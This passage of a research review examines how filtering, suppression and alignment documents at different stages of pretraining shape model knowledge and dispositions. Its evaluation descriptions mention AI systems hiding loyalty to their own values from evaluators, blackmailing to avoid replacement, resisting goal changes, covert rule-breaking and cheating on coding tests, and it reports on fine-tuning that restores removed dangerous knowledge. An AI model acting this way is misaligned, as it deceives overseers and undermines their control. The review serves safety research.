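This is a reason to expect the amount of labelled text to matter more than when it appears in training. If so, a developer who starts late could partly compensate by labelling more densely, perhaps by repeating harmful documents with their labels. The earlier results on learning rates suggest doing this before the learning rate falls. No experiment has tested labels in this way.

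The form of the labels may matter as much as their timing. Li and colleagues note that the randomly placed tags are much less effective without SafeBeam, whereas verdicts that follow the text they judge also work with ordinary decoding. Commenting on harmless text as well as harmful text also seems to help. When Minder and colleagues attached their reflections only to harmful documents, or only to harmless ones, their models followed the intended values less closely and resisted jailbreaks less well.

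A developer who is unsure about labels can keep the option open by adding the control tokens to the vocabulary at the start and labelling a small share of the text. This would give the model some practice with the tokens and might avoid the drop that followed when they were introduced late. Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2, where labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data gave good results on toxicity. How small that fraction can be for other harms is unknown.

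## Must harmful material be filtered out from the start?

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model probably requires filtering from the start, because starting later does not remove what the model has already learned. There is less reason to filter out all harmful material when the concern is the model's dispositions, such as whether it insults people or refuses harmful requests. In one set of experiments, small models that had trained on some toxic text were easier to make civil afterwards than models that had trained on almost none.

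Developers may filter training data to keep a model from learning specific facts, such as laboratory methods that could help someone make a biological weapon, or to shape how it tends to behave. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

### Filtering biology from pretraining and midtraining

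O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that stands in for truly dangerous knowledge.

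Their filter had two stages:

1. A blocklist of technical terms screened every document. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, stayed in the data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about biological threats.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. Using both the blocklist and the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models repeated a little of their remaining text so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

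The table gives accuracy on the biothreat questions, both with the answer options shown and with each answer scored separately. Guessing would give about 25%. The last column is an average over four general tests.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biothreat, options shown | Biothreat, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
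| Blocklist only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Every filtered model had its data filtered in both pretraining and midtraining, and only the strictness of the filter varied. The results therefore cannot show whether filtering in just one of them would have been enough. Testing this would take fairly little compute, because the team released both filtered and unfiltered checkpoints from the end of pretraining. Researchers could midtrain the filtered checkpoint on unfiltered data and the unfiltered checkpoint on filtered data. Each run would need only 50 billion tokens, or 9% of a full training run.

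O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers to see how easily the missing knowledge would return. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biothreat scores unchanged.

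305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect getting good data to be harder, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

Adding false information late did not make filtering more effective. The team rewrote biology papers to contain errors and mixed them into the midtraining data, but this often raised the filtered models' biothreat scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the tests.

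Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone puts in its prompt. The filtered models did well on biothreat questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences, but for this reason it advises developers to combine filtering with others.

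### What happens when filtering starts late

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on timing. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents because medical facts often appear in documents about other subjects. Only about 23% of their documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents that a whole-document classifier labelled as medical, about half the tokens were not medical.

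They tested two versions. In masking, the model could read a medical token but did not train to predict it. In removal, a placeholder also replaced the token, so the model could not read it either. To measure the effect, they compared the computation spent on a filtered model with what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

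For the largest models, filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, while removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine.

In an appendix, Rathi and Radford varied when masking began, using models of up to 521 million weights. Delaying masking until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, and they conclude that filtering early matters.

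Delaying the filter also increased the amount of medical text the model saw. A model whose filter starts 40% of the way through training has already trained on 40% of the medical text, and that exposure may explain the whole loss of effectiveness. Another of their experiments supports this explanation, since it suggests that a model learns a good deal from a little medical text. When they made the classifier less accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less.

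The experiment varied when filtering started but not when it ended. A model filtered only for the first 60% of training would also see 40% of the medical text, but it would see that text last, with no later training to weaken what it had learned. It might therefore know more medicine than the model whose filter started late, as long as the learning rate was still high enough. The result shows that a filter must cover the early part of training, but not that early exposure does more harm than the same amount of late exposure.

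### Actively suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering leaves a model without instruction on a topic, but it may still pick up some of the topic from related text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used part of the removed text to push the model away from medical knowledge. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical quarter of what they had removed, but in the direction that made the model worse at predicting it. Leaving out the details of the optimizer, the two kinds of step are:

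ordinary step: weights ← weights − η × slope of the loss on the remaining text

suppression step: weights ← weights + c × η × slope of the loss on medical text

Here η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. These extra steps added about 2% to the computation.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. Among models with 1 billion weights, the one with only document filtering needed 100,000 tokens, and the one with only token filtering needed 230,000. The model with suppression during pretraining needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as the model with only document filtering.

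Suppression after pretraining did much less. The researchers applied RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal representation of a topic, to a filtered model, using the same number of medical tokens. That model needed only 0.15 million tokens to catch up. However, RMU differs from the suppression steps in more than timing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from acting during pretraining.

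The onset experiment is more informative. Glarou and Jaggi started suppression after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining and kept the number of suppression steps the same. They adjusted the strength so that each model had roughly the same loss on general text. The table gives the fine-tuning each model needed, as a multiple of what filtering alone required:

| Model size (weights) | Suppression from 0% | From 20% | From 60% |
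|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | not tested | 16.0 |

Late suppression was the hardest to undo at every model size, even though later starts used a lower strength and the learning rate had fallen, making the steps smaller. If early training had largely fixed what the model could do with medical text, weaker suppression that began 60% of the way through training should have achieved less. This favours the late-shaping reading, though only for knowledge, not conduct.

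Starting late also had a drawback in the largest model tested this way, where starting at 60% raised the loss on biology questions by 1.02, compared with 0.70 for starting at the beginning. Starting at the beginning kept about 85% of the resistance, so it may be the better choice for larger models. Each setting had only one pretraining run, so the small differences are uncertain.

The 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning that undid suppression were only 0.01% of that model's pretraining, and plain document filtering failed after far less. Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood hundreds of millions of tokens, which may be because that study tested answers to biology questions rather than how well models predicted medical papers. A model might get better at predicting papers partly by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs facts to answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi's own results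 fit this explanation, since the suppressed models still did worse than filtered ones on medical questions after catching up on medical papers.

### Why the position of harmful data affects relearning

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of position more directly. They trained a language model with 160 million weights on a fixed amount of text from a target task and varied where that text came among other training data. They did this for a news classification task and a text generation task. The later the target text came, the faster the model tended to relearn the task.

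A model with a single weight shows one reason. The weight starts at zero. One harmful example pulls it towards +1 or −1, and every safe example pulls it back towards zero. If each step covers a share η of the remaining distance and n safe examples follow the harmful one, the size of the weight at the end is

η × (1 − η)ⁿ

With η = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 if the harmful example comes last but only about 0.0005 if 50 safe examples follow it. The early example has almost no effect on behaviour, and the weight has to move slightly further for the model to relearn it. But the weight's sign still shows exactly which harmful example the model saw. Later training on other text can therefore hide the effects of early exposure while leaving a trace of it in the model.

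This suggests that a lapse in filtering near the end of training could do more harm than an equal lapse at the beginning. The evidence comes from a small model and harmless tasks, so it's only a weak guide to dangerous knowledge in large models.

Rosati and colleagues also show that removing information from the training data does not guarantee that a model will relearn it slowly. A model that has never seen a harmful document may still have learned most of what it needs to understand one from safe text. The speed of fine-tuning also depends on properties of the weights unrelated to what the model knows. In short fine-tuning runs on the *Deep Ignorance* models, differences in these properties were enough to remove the filtered model's advantage. The filtered model's resistance is therefore less certain than the original results suggest, although the short runs do not test the full 10,000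 steps. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still slow an attacker down.

### The case for letting a model see some harmful text

The main objection to filtering as a way to shape a model's dispositions is that the model may need to recognise harm to avoid it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language. They pretrained models with about 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. These posts made up 0% to 25% of the training data. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

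Their reasoning concerns how a network stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here the directions vᵢ and vⱼ have length one, so their overlap is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a feature's entanglement was high when the feature was rare in the training data and fell as it became more common. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap heavily with those of harmless concepts, and suppressing it would disturb those concepts too.

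The language models seemed to follow this pattern. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% forum text than from that of a clean model. The researchers then tried several ways of reducing toxicity after pretraining. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of texts about groups such as ethnic minorities:

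| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The models trained with forum text were more toxic than the others before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. A second set of prompts gave the same ordering. For steering, the benefit peaked at around 10% forum text and shrank at higher shares.

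Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained with forum text, so it is better to compare them at settings that harm prediction by similar amounts. On ToxiGen, the forum-text model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text much better. On the second set of prompts, the weakly steered forum-text model was about as toxic as the clean model with medium steering, again with less harm to prediction.

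The benefit was small for supervised fine-tuning, one of the most common forms of post-training. The evidence on jailbreaks is also weak. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the model trained with forum text and 46% against the model trained on clean data, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text but not when the models saw it, so their results don't directly show whether timing matters.

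Their account may help explain why the model Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text was the least safe under standard decoding. Complete filtering removes most of the examples of harm that a model could learn from, whereas rewritten and labelled documents still let it learn what harm looks like.

### The reply from the filtering side

O'Brien and colleagues largely accept this objection for dispositions but reject it for knowledge. A model needs precise facts to help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and those facts come from a small share of documents. Toxicity requires no such facts, so a model could produce it after training on almost any text. They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, which filtered and rewrote harmful web pages, and found that filtering for generally harmful content did not consistently protect these models against fine-tuning.

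Rathi and Radford's results show that a model can learn to avoid a topic it knows little about. They trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. After the same refusal training, the model whose training data had medical tokens filtered out refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.

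This reply depends on how the filter works. Models trained with masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than models trained without filtering, and a model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model with tokens removed only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. In a related test, small models trained with token filtering had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Recognising abuse is more like that second task, because insults use mostly familiar words and the model must judge how someone is using them.

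The two positions are therefore compatible. A developer could remove detailed instructions for making weapons while keeping enough rude, deceptive or violent text for the model to recognise such behaviour. Choosing what to remove is harder in practice, because researchers cannot yet reliably tell which text produces which abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats curating training data as an open problem. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to misalignment, for example to filtering stories about AI systems turning against people, but they did not test this.

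### Late filtering and late release

Filtering late does not undo earlier exposure, but a developer who filters from the start can still teach the withheld material later. Developers who are unsure whether a model should have some kind of knowledge therefore have a reason to start with the stricter filter.

Rathi and Radford found that late masking was much less effective than early masking, at least for medical knowledge in models of up to 521 million weights. Experiments on suppressing knowledge after pretraining also suggest that late intervention is less effective, because the knowledge usually returns after a little fine-tuning.

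Fine-tuning on medical papers taught filtered models to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. Rathi and Radford infer that a developer could restore the full range of withheld knowledge with little compute, because they found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early. They propose that a developer could release a filtered model to the public and a retrained version to trusted users. Their onset experiment did not test whether the knowledge can be restored this way, since it never returned withheld text to a filtered model.

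The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* gives a rough idea of how much extra training it would take to add filtered documents back late in pretraining. If the 8.4% of pretraining documents it removed were of average length, they would contain about 42 billion tokens, and training on them once would add about 8% to the original training. Nobody has shown that one late pass would restore what the model would have learned from the same documents spread throughout pretraining, and a low learning rate could make that pass much less effective.

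Dispositions do not show the same asymmetry. In Li and colleagues' experiments, early exposure to toxic text made later correction easier. If the benefit comes from learning a clear concept of harm, a model would need that exposure before or during its alignment training, but not necessarily from the first token. This is also an inference, because no experiment has compared how well models respond to correction when the same amount of toxic text comes at the beginning or the end of pretraining.

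## Does alignment text added at the end work as well as text spread throughout?

A small amount of alignment text added at the end can work almost as well as eleven times as much text spread throughout training, at least when the test resembles the text. For broader values, starting early had a large advantage in the experiment that best matched the amount of text. However, the model that started late also trained at a lower average learning rate and with a different loss, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

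### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Web text contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown. TurnTrout (2025) warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training on such text might make real models behave the same way. A base model learns to predict the behaviour of many kinds of characters, and developers then have it play an AI assistant. If the AI systems in its training text mostly behave badly, the model may assign a high probability to bad behaviour in that role.

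Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes under the pen name TurnTrout, says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. The models differed only in what their data contained about AI. For one, a keyword filter removed most text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. Two others had synthetic documents added to the unfiltered text, making up about 1% of each stage. These documents were news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

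The test used 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it adopt the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts about AI safety. For the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts, other language models wrote roughly 2,800 documents of each kind on similar situations. The remaining 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

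The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore did much more than removing bad ones. Adding bad examples had a small effect, and none on the held-out questions.

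The 45% figure is weaker evidence that web text teaches bad conduct than it may seem. Guessing would give 50%. Always choosing the first option would too, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, so some of its misaligned choices may reflect a poor understanding of the question.

### Moving the documents to the end

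To test timing, Tice and colleagues trained more models, adding synthetic documents only late in training. For one group, they spread 500 million tokens of these documents thinly through midtraining. For another, they completed ordinary midtraining and then trained on 1 billion more tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from midtraining. They call this stage the final 1% of training, but it was closer to 0.2%.

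All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations followed by preference training. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The post-training figures are for models given no system prompt, which is a standing instruction that can tell a model what role to play.

| When the documents came | Synthetic tokens | Aligned documents: before → after post-training | Misaligned documents: before → after post-training |
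|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% → 34.9% | 44.7% → 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% → 13.2% | 50.8% → 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% → 24.2% | 67.2% → 44.6% |
| Last stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% → 15.2% | 73.5% → 45.7% |

Before post-training, documents added later changed alignment more, for better or worse. After post-training, aligned documents added in the last stage worked nearly as well as those spread throughout, with one-eleventh as many synthetic tokens. Documents added in midtraining did clearly worse than either.

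The order of the top two is uncertain. Their difference of two percentage points is not much larger than the variation between prompt wordings. In a second set of models, trained on filtered web text, adding the documents in the last stage did better than spreading them throughout (11.9% against 15.6%), but the order reversed with each of three system prompts.

This may be why researchers summarise the result differently. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, cite it as showing that placing such data near the end is somewhat less effective, while Tice and colleagues stress that adding it late provides most of the benefit.

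At each timing, the aligned and misaligned versions used documents on the same topics, so the difference between the versions comes mainly from the conduct the documents described. After post-training, this difference was about 14 points when the documents were spread throughout training, 20 when they were added in midtraining and 31 when they were added in the last stage. The three timings ranked in the same order on the held-out questions and with every system prompt.

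The late effects did not wear off faster either. The last-stage models kept about 42% of their original difference after post-training, while the other two pairs kept about a third. If late data had only shallow effects, as the early-commitment reading implies, the last-stage models should have kept less.

### What the early documents added

The models trained on synthetic documents throughout and those trained on them only in midtraining had the same synthetic text during midtraining. The main difference was that the first group had already been trained on 5 billion synthetic tokens, so comparing the two groups shows what the early documents added.

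The early text lowered the misalignment rate after post-training with both aligned and misaligned documents. The rate fell by 11 points with aligned documents, from 24.2% to 13.2%, and by about 18 points with misaligned ones. If early text mainly instilled the conduct it described, the misaligned documents should have raised the rate, so the drop with aligned documents is not clear support for starting early.

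One possible explanation is that early exposure to either kind of document helps a model represent the difference between the option an AI chooses and the one it rejects, which post-training could then use. Both kinds describe an AI facing such a choice and explain why it rejected the alternative. Tice and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite the finding that models trained on some toxic forum text were easier to make civil afterwards.

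The model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining became much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the rate of those documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. Midtraining also introduced a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the model may have been learning how to answer this type of test.

Each condition had only one training run, so either pattern could also be partly due to chance. Training each model cost about $35,000, which ruled out repeating the runs with different random seeds. The reported error margins reflect only variation across the eight ways of wording and ordering each question.

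### A fork late in training

The late models are also evidence about early basin commitment. The aligned and misaligned midtraining models started from the same checkpoint, after 500 billion tokens, and their midtraining text differed only in the documents that made up about 1% of it. By the end of midtraining, the aligned model chose the misaligned option 6% of the time, and the misaligned model chose it 67% of the time.

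The last-stage models separated even later, after 550 billion tokens. About 240 training steps were enough to produce rates of 1% and 74%.

This resembles the fork experiments in image classifiers, except that the two copies saw different data. Even if language models commit to a basin as late in training as ResNet-50 did, these forks came long after that point. Either the documents moved at least one copy into another basin, or the two copies are in the same basin but behave very differently. Either way, the late data did much more than refine what the model had already learned.

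Nobody has measured the loss barrier between the copies, so it is unclear which of these happened. Other researchers could measure the barrier, since Tice and colleagues released their models.

### How far the timing result reaches

The late stages of this experiment started at a high learning rate. The rate had fallen to 4% of its peak by the end of pretraining, but the researchers raised it to 75% of that peak for midtraining and let it fall to zero. They then raised it to the same level again for the last stage. The same documents would probably have had less effect at the end of a single falling schedule.

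The two late groups shared this schedule and saw the same amount of synthetic text, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with the models that saw documents throughout. But the synthetic text made up half the tokens in the last stage, instead of 1%. The stronger effect of the last stage could come from this higher concentration, from the small amount of ordinary text that followed, or from both.

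The test questions also closely resembled the training documents. If the documents were of average length, even the small dose included about 250 documents for each matched scenario. The held-out questions only partly address this concern, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in the same format and about the same kinds of risk.

Results with other text suggest that the similarity matters. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction in midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give the characters a loyal AI companion. These stories had a much smaller effect than the targeted documents, but they also had fewer tokens about AI conduct and took place in less dangerous situations, which could also explain the difference. The targeted documents also did not change the models' general personality much, as measured by a questionnaire.

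The multiple-choice questions are also a limited measure of behavior, because the models only had to pick a letter, with no tools to use and no long task in which a bad disposition might emerge. Alignment text also modestly lowered average scores on seven general benchmarks, from 49% to 45% for the model with aligned documents throughout and to 47% for both late models.

### Post-training and further fine-tuning

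Post-training made every model trained on aligned documents somewhat more misaligned, although all remained much less misaligned than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the post-training safety examples, which mostly taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and the test, which concerned deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour by the AI itself.

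The remaining differences were fairly durable. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, the models largely kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training. This is evidence against the idea that further training makes a model revert to what it learned in pretraining, at least for this kind of fine-tuning.

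Aligned documents did not protect against a more harmful kind of fine-tuning. Training on bad advice in one area can make a model misaligned in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four main models showed this effect after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and none consistently resisted it better than the others. The test did not include the late models, so it cannot show whether timing affects this resistance. In a different setting, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found that a small share of conflicting fine-tuning examples could override motives taught in midtraining.

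### Reflections from the first token

Minder and colleagues reached a different conclusion with another kind of text. Their starting point is the theory that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, each with its own values and style, and that post-training assembles the assistant from these. They wanted to give the model one well-defined persona to draw on instead. The method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, works as follows:

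1. A classifier rates web documents for harm. The researchers select all the harmful ones and a similar amount of harmless text, which together make up about 10% of documents.
2. A language model reads each selected document up to a random point and writes a short first-person reflection on it. The reflection follows a constitution, a written list of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, harm and power.
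3. Software inserts the reflection at that point, after a token that marks the assistant's voice. It also prevents the model from using the reflection to predict the rest of the document.
4. After pretraining, the model trains on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the same reflective voice. This step, called persona binding, connects the persona to the assistant.

The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training text. The main models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One had reflections in its training text from the start, one only in midtraining, and one in both. Two comparison models had none, and one of these was not trained to predict harmful documents. Post-training was the same for all five.

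To match the dose of reflections, the late model saw every annotated document again in midtraining, this time with its reflection. It trained to predict only the reflections, because it had already trained on the documents.

### The advantage of starting early

The first test, ConstitutionEval, has 678 questions about what to do in a realistic situation. Only one of the four options follows the constitution, which the model does not see. The finished models chose whichever letter came first about 95% of the time, so the researchers showed each question in four orders and added up the log-probabilities:

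score of an option = sum over the four orders of log p(the letter standing for that option)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The model with early reflections chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. On the hardest third of the questions, the model with early reflections scored about 14 points higher than the one with late reflections.

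The second test used moral dilemmas in which an AI could choose a risky action, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial so patients can keep using the drug. The early model chose risky actions about 18 points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the late one. Late reflections therefore brought no improvement on this test.

The early models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the others favoured learning and creativity. Contrary to the trend for other risks, the ordinary model was the least likely to resist people's attempts to change its behaviour or goals. Such resistance is a central concern in alignment.

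For jailbreaks, the result on timing was the opposite. All the models with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the comparison models did, and late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals taught in post-training.

The advantage of starting early was greater in the larger model. In a smaller version with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the early model beat the late one by only about 4 points on risky choices and by about 7 points on the hard constitution questions. The two versions differed in size, architecture and amount of training, so it is unclear which difference made early reflections more useful in the larger one.

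After fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models did worse on both value tests, but those with early reflections remained ahead. Resistance to harmful requests fell sharply in every model, regardless of when its reflections were introduced. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training restored this resistance and recovered most of the lost value alignment.

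### Timing may not explain the whole difference

The matched dose makes this a better test of timing than most, but the early and late models differed in other ways. The early model saw its reflections while the learning rate was at its peak for 90% of training and falling to zero for the last 10%. Ignoring the short warm-up, its average rate was

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95% of the peak

The late model was trained on all of its reflections while the learning rate fell steadily from its peak to zero, averaging 50% of the peak. Earlier experiments on mathematics text showed that new material added late works best if the learning rate stays high, so the falling rate alone may have weakened the effect of the late reflections.

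The two models also differed in which text the loss covered. The early model learned to predict each document and its reflection together, while the late model trained only on the reflection when it saw the document again. In an experiment with the smaller model, Minder and colleagues inserted reflections from the start but removed the loss on the harmful documents. That model scored about the same as an ordinary model on the constitution test. Training on the text and the reflection together may therefore matter as much as starting early.

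That experiment applies only partly to the late model, which had trained on the harmful documents earlier in pretraining. The smaller models' scores were also close together. The best scored 37% on the constitution test, compared with 26% for the ordinary model and 25% for guessing.

A wider range of contexts cannot explain the advantage, because the late model was trained on the same reflections in the same 51 million documents. That wider range was one of the reasons for putting values into pretraining.

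The early reflections also had little visible effect until post-training. At the end of pretraining, the early model scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the ordinary model 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On risky choices, the gap was about 3 points before post-training and 18 afterwards.

That growth depended on post-training that matched the reflections. When the researchers post-trained on the same questions with their original answers, most of the early model's extra advantage on the moral dilemmas disappeared. The early text seems to have given the model something that suitable post-training could bring out, rather than determining its behaviour by itself.

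Minder and colleagues cite several timing studies to argue for an early start, but the evidence is mixed. In the critical-period experiments by Achille and colleagues, for example, only some kinds of early training did lasting harm. The revised version of the onset study by Sam and colleagues favours starting at the very beginning only for steering with tags.

The other studies they cite concern early exposure to data that developers would normally save for fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this in models with 135 million weights. In all four training pipelines, mixing post-training data into pretraining helped the models retain what they learned from that data after later fine-tuning. This supports the idea that early exposure makes later learning more durable, but the study measured how well the models predicted text, not how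 they behaved.

### Do the two results conflict?

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because the experiments tested different things:

| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | Documents about AI systems making high-stakes choices | First-person reflections on ordinary web pages |
| Early dose compared with late dose | 11 times as large | The same |
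| Average learning rate for late text | About 38% of the pretraining peak | About 50% of the peak |
| Post-training | Standard data, not matched to the documents | Answers rewritten to match the reflections |
| What late text changed | Choices in similar scenarios | Resistance to jailbreaks |
| What late text barely changed | General personality | Choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas |

The most plausible explanation for the conflicting results is how far the model had to generalise. The documents about AI systems described almost exactly the choices in the test. The reflections commented on ordinary web pages, and the model had to apply the same values to dilemmas about AI conduct that its training never targeted. Late text may be enough to teach a model what to do in situations the text describes, but the model may need to develop broader values alongside everything else it learns.

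A low learning rate is probably not the only reason late reflections failed, because the late documents had a lower average rate, relative to the pretraining peak, and still changed behaviour greatly. But a direct lesson may need less training than a general value, so a low rate could still have contributed to the reflections' failure.

In both experiments, adding early text to the same late text improved behaviour after post-training. The reason is unclear from Tice and colleagues' results, because early documents about misaligned AI also helped. Minder and colleagues found some evidence that familiarity with the subject is not enough. Their smaller models that saw neutral summaries or third-person comments from the start scored close to an ordinary model on the constitution test.

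A fairer test of late reflections would train the model on the reflections and the documents together while the learning rate is still high. If the early model still did much better after the same post-training, that would be strong evidence that some values need to enter early. It would not show that basins are the cause, because the early and late models start to differ near the beginning of training, when even reshuffling the data can lead two networks to different basins. The models might therefore end in different basins whether or not basins affect their values.

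## Do the effects survive post-training?

The effects of late alignment text often survive post-training, but they tend to weaken when later training does not support the same behaviour, and a few contrary examples can reverse them. To conclude from this that the effects of late data are superficial, we would need to know that the effects of early data survive the same training. Most studies that report fading tested only late data.

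An effect can also be missing after post-training because it never extended to the kind of task being tested. Training documents might improve a model's answers to written questions without changing how it acts as an agent, in which case a test of agentic behavior would find no effect even if post-training had erased nothing.

### Reasoning training after late documents

The best-known negative result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. One version trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems behaving well. Another trained on the same number of documents about AI systems behaving badly, and the third skipped this stage.

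All three versions then went through the same reasoning training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

The three models ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, with the model trained on aligned documents scoring best and the one trained on misaligned documents scoring worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the questions drawn from a textbook.

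The pattern did not hold across seven chat tests. On five of them, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly. The model trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario where a model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing someone, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on all seven tests as the model trained without these documents.

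The agentic tests checked for covert rule-breaking and for cheating on coding problems with no honest solution. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

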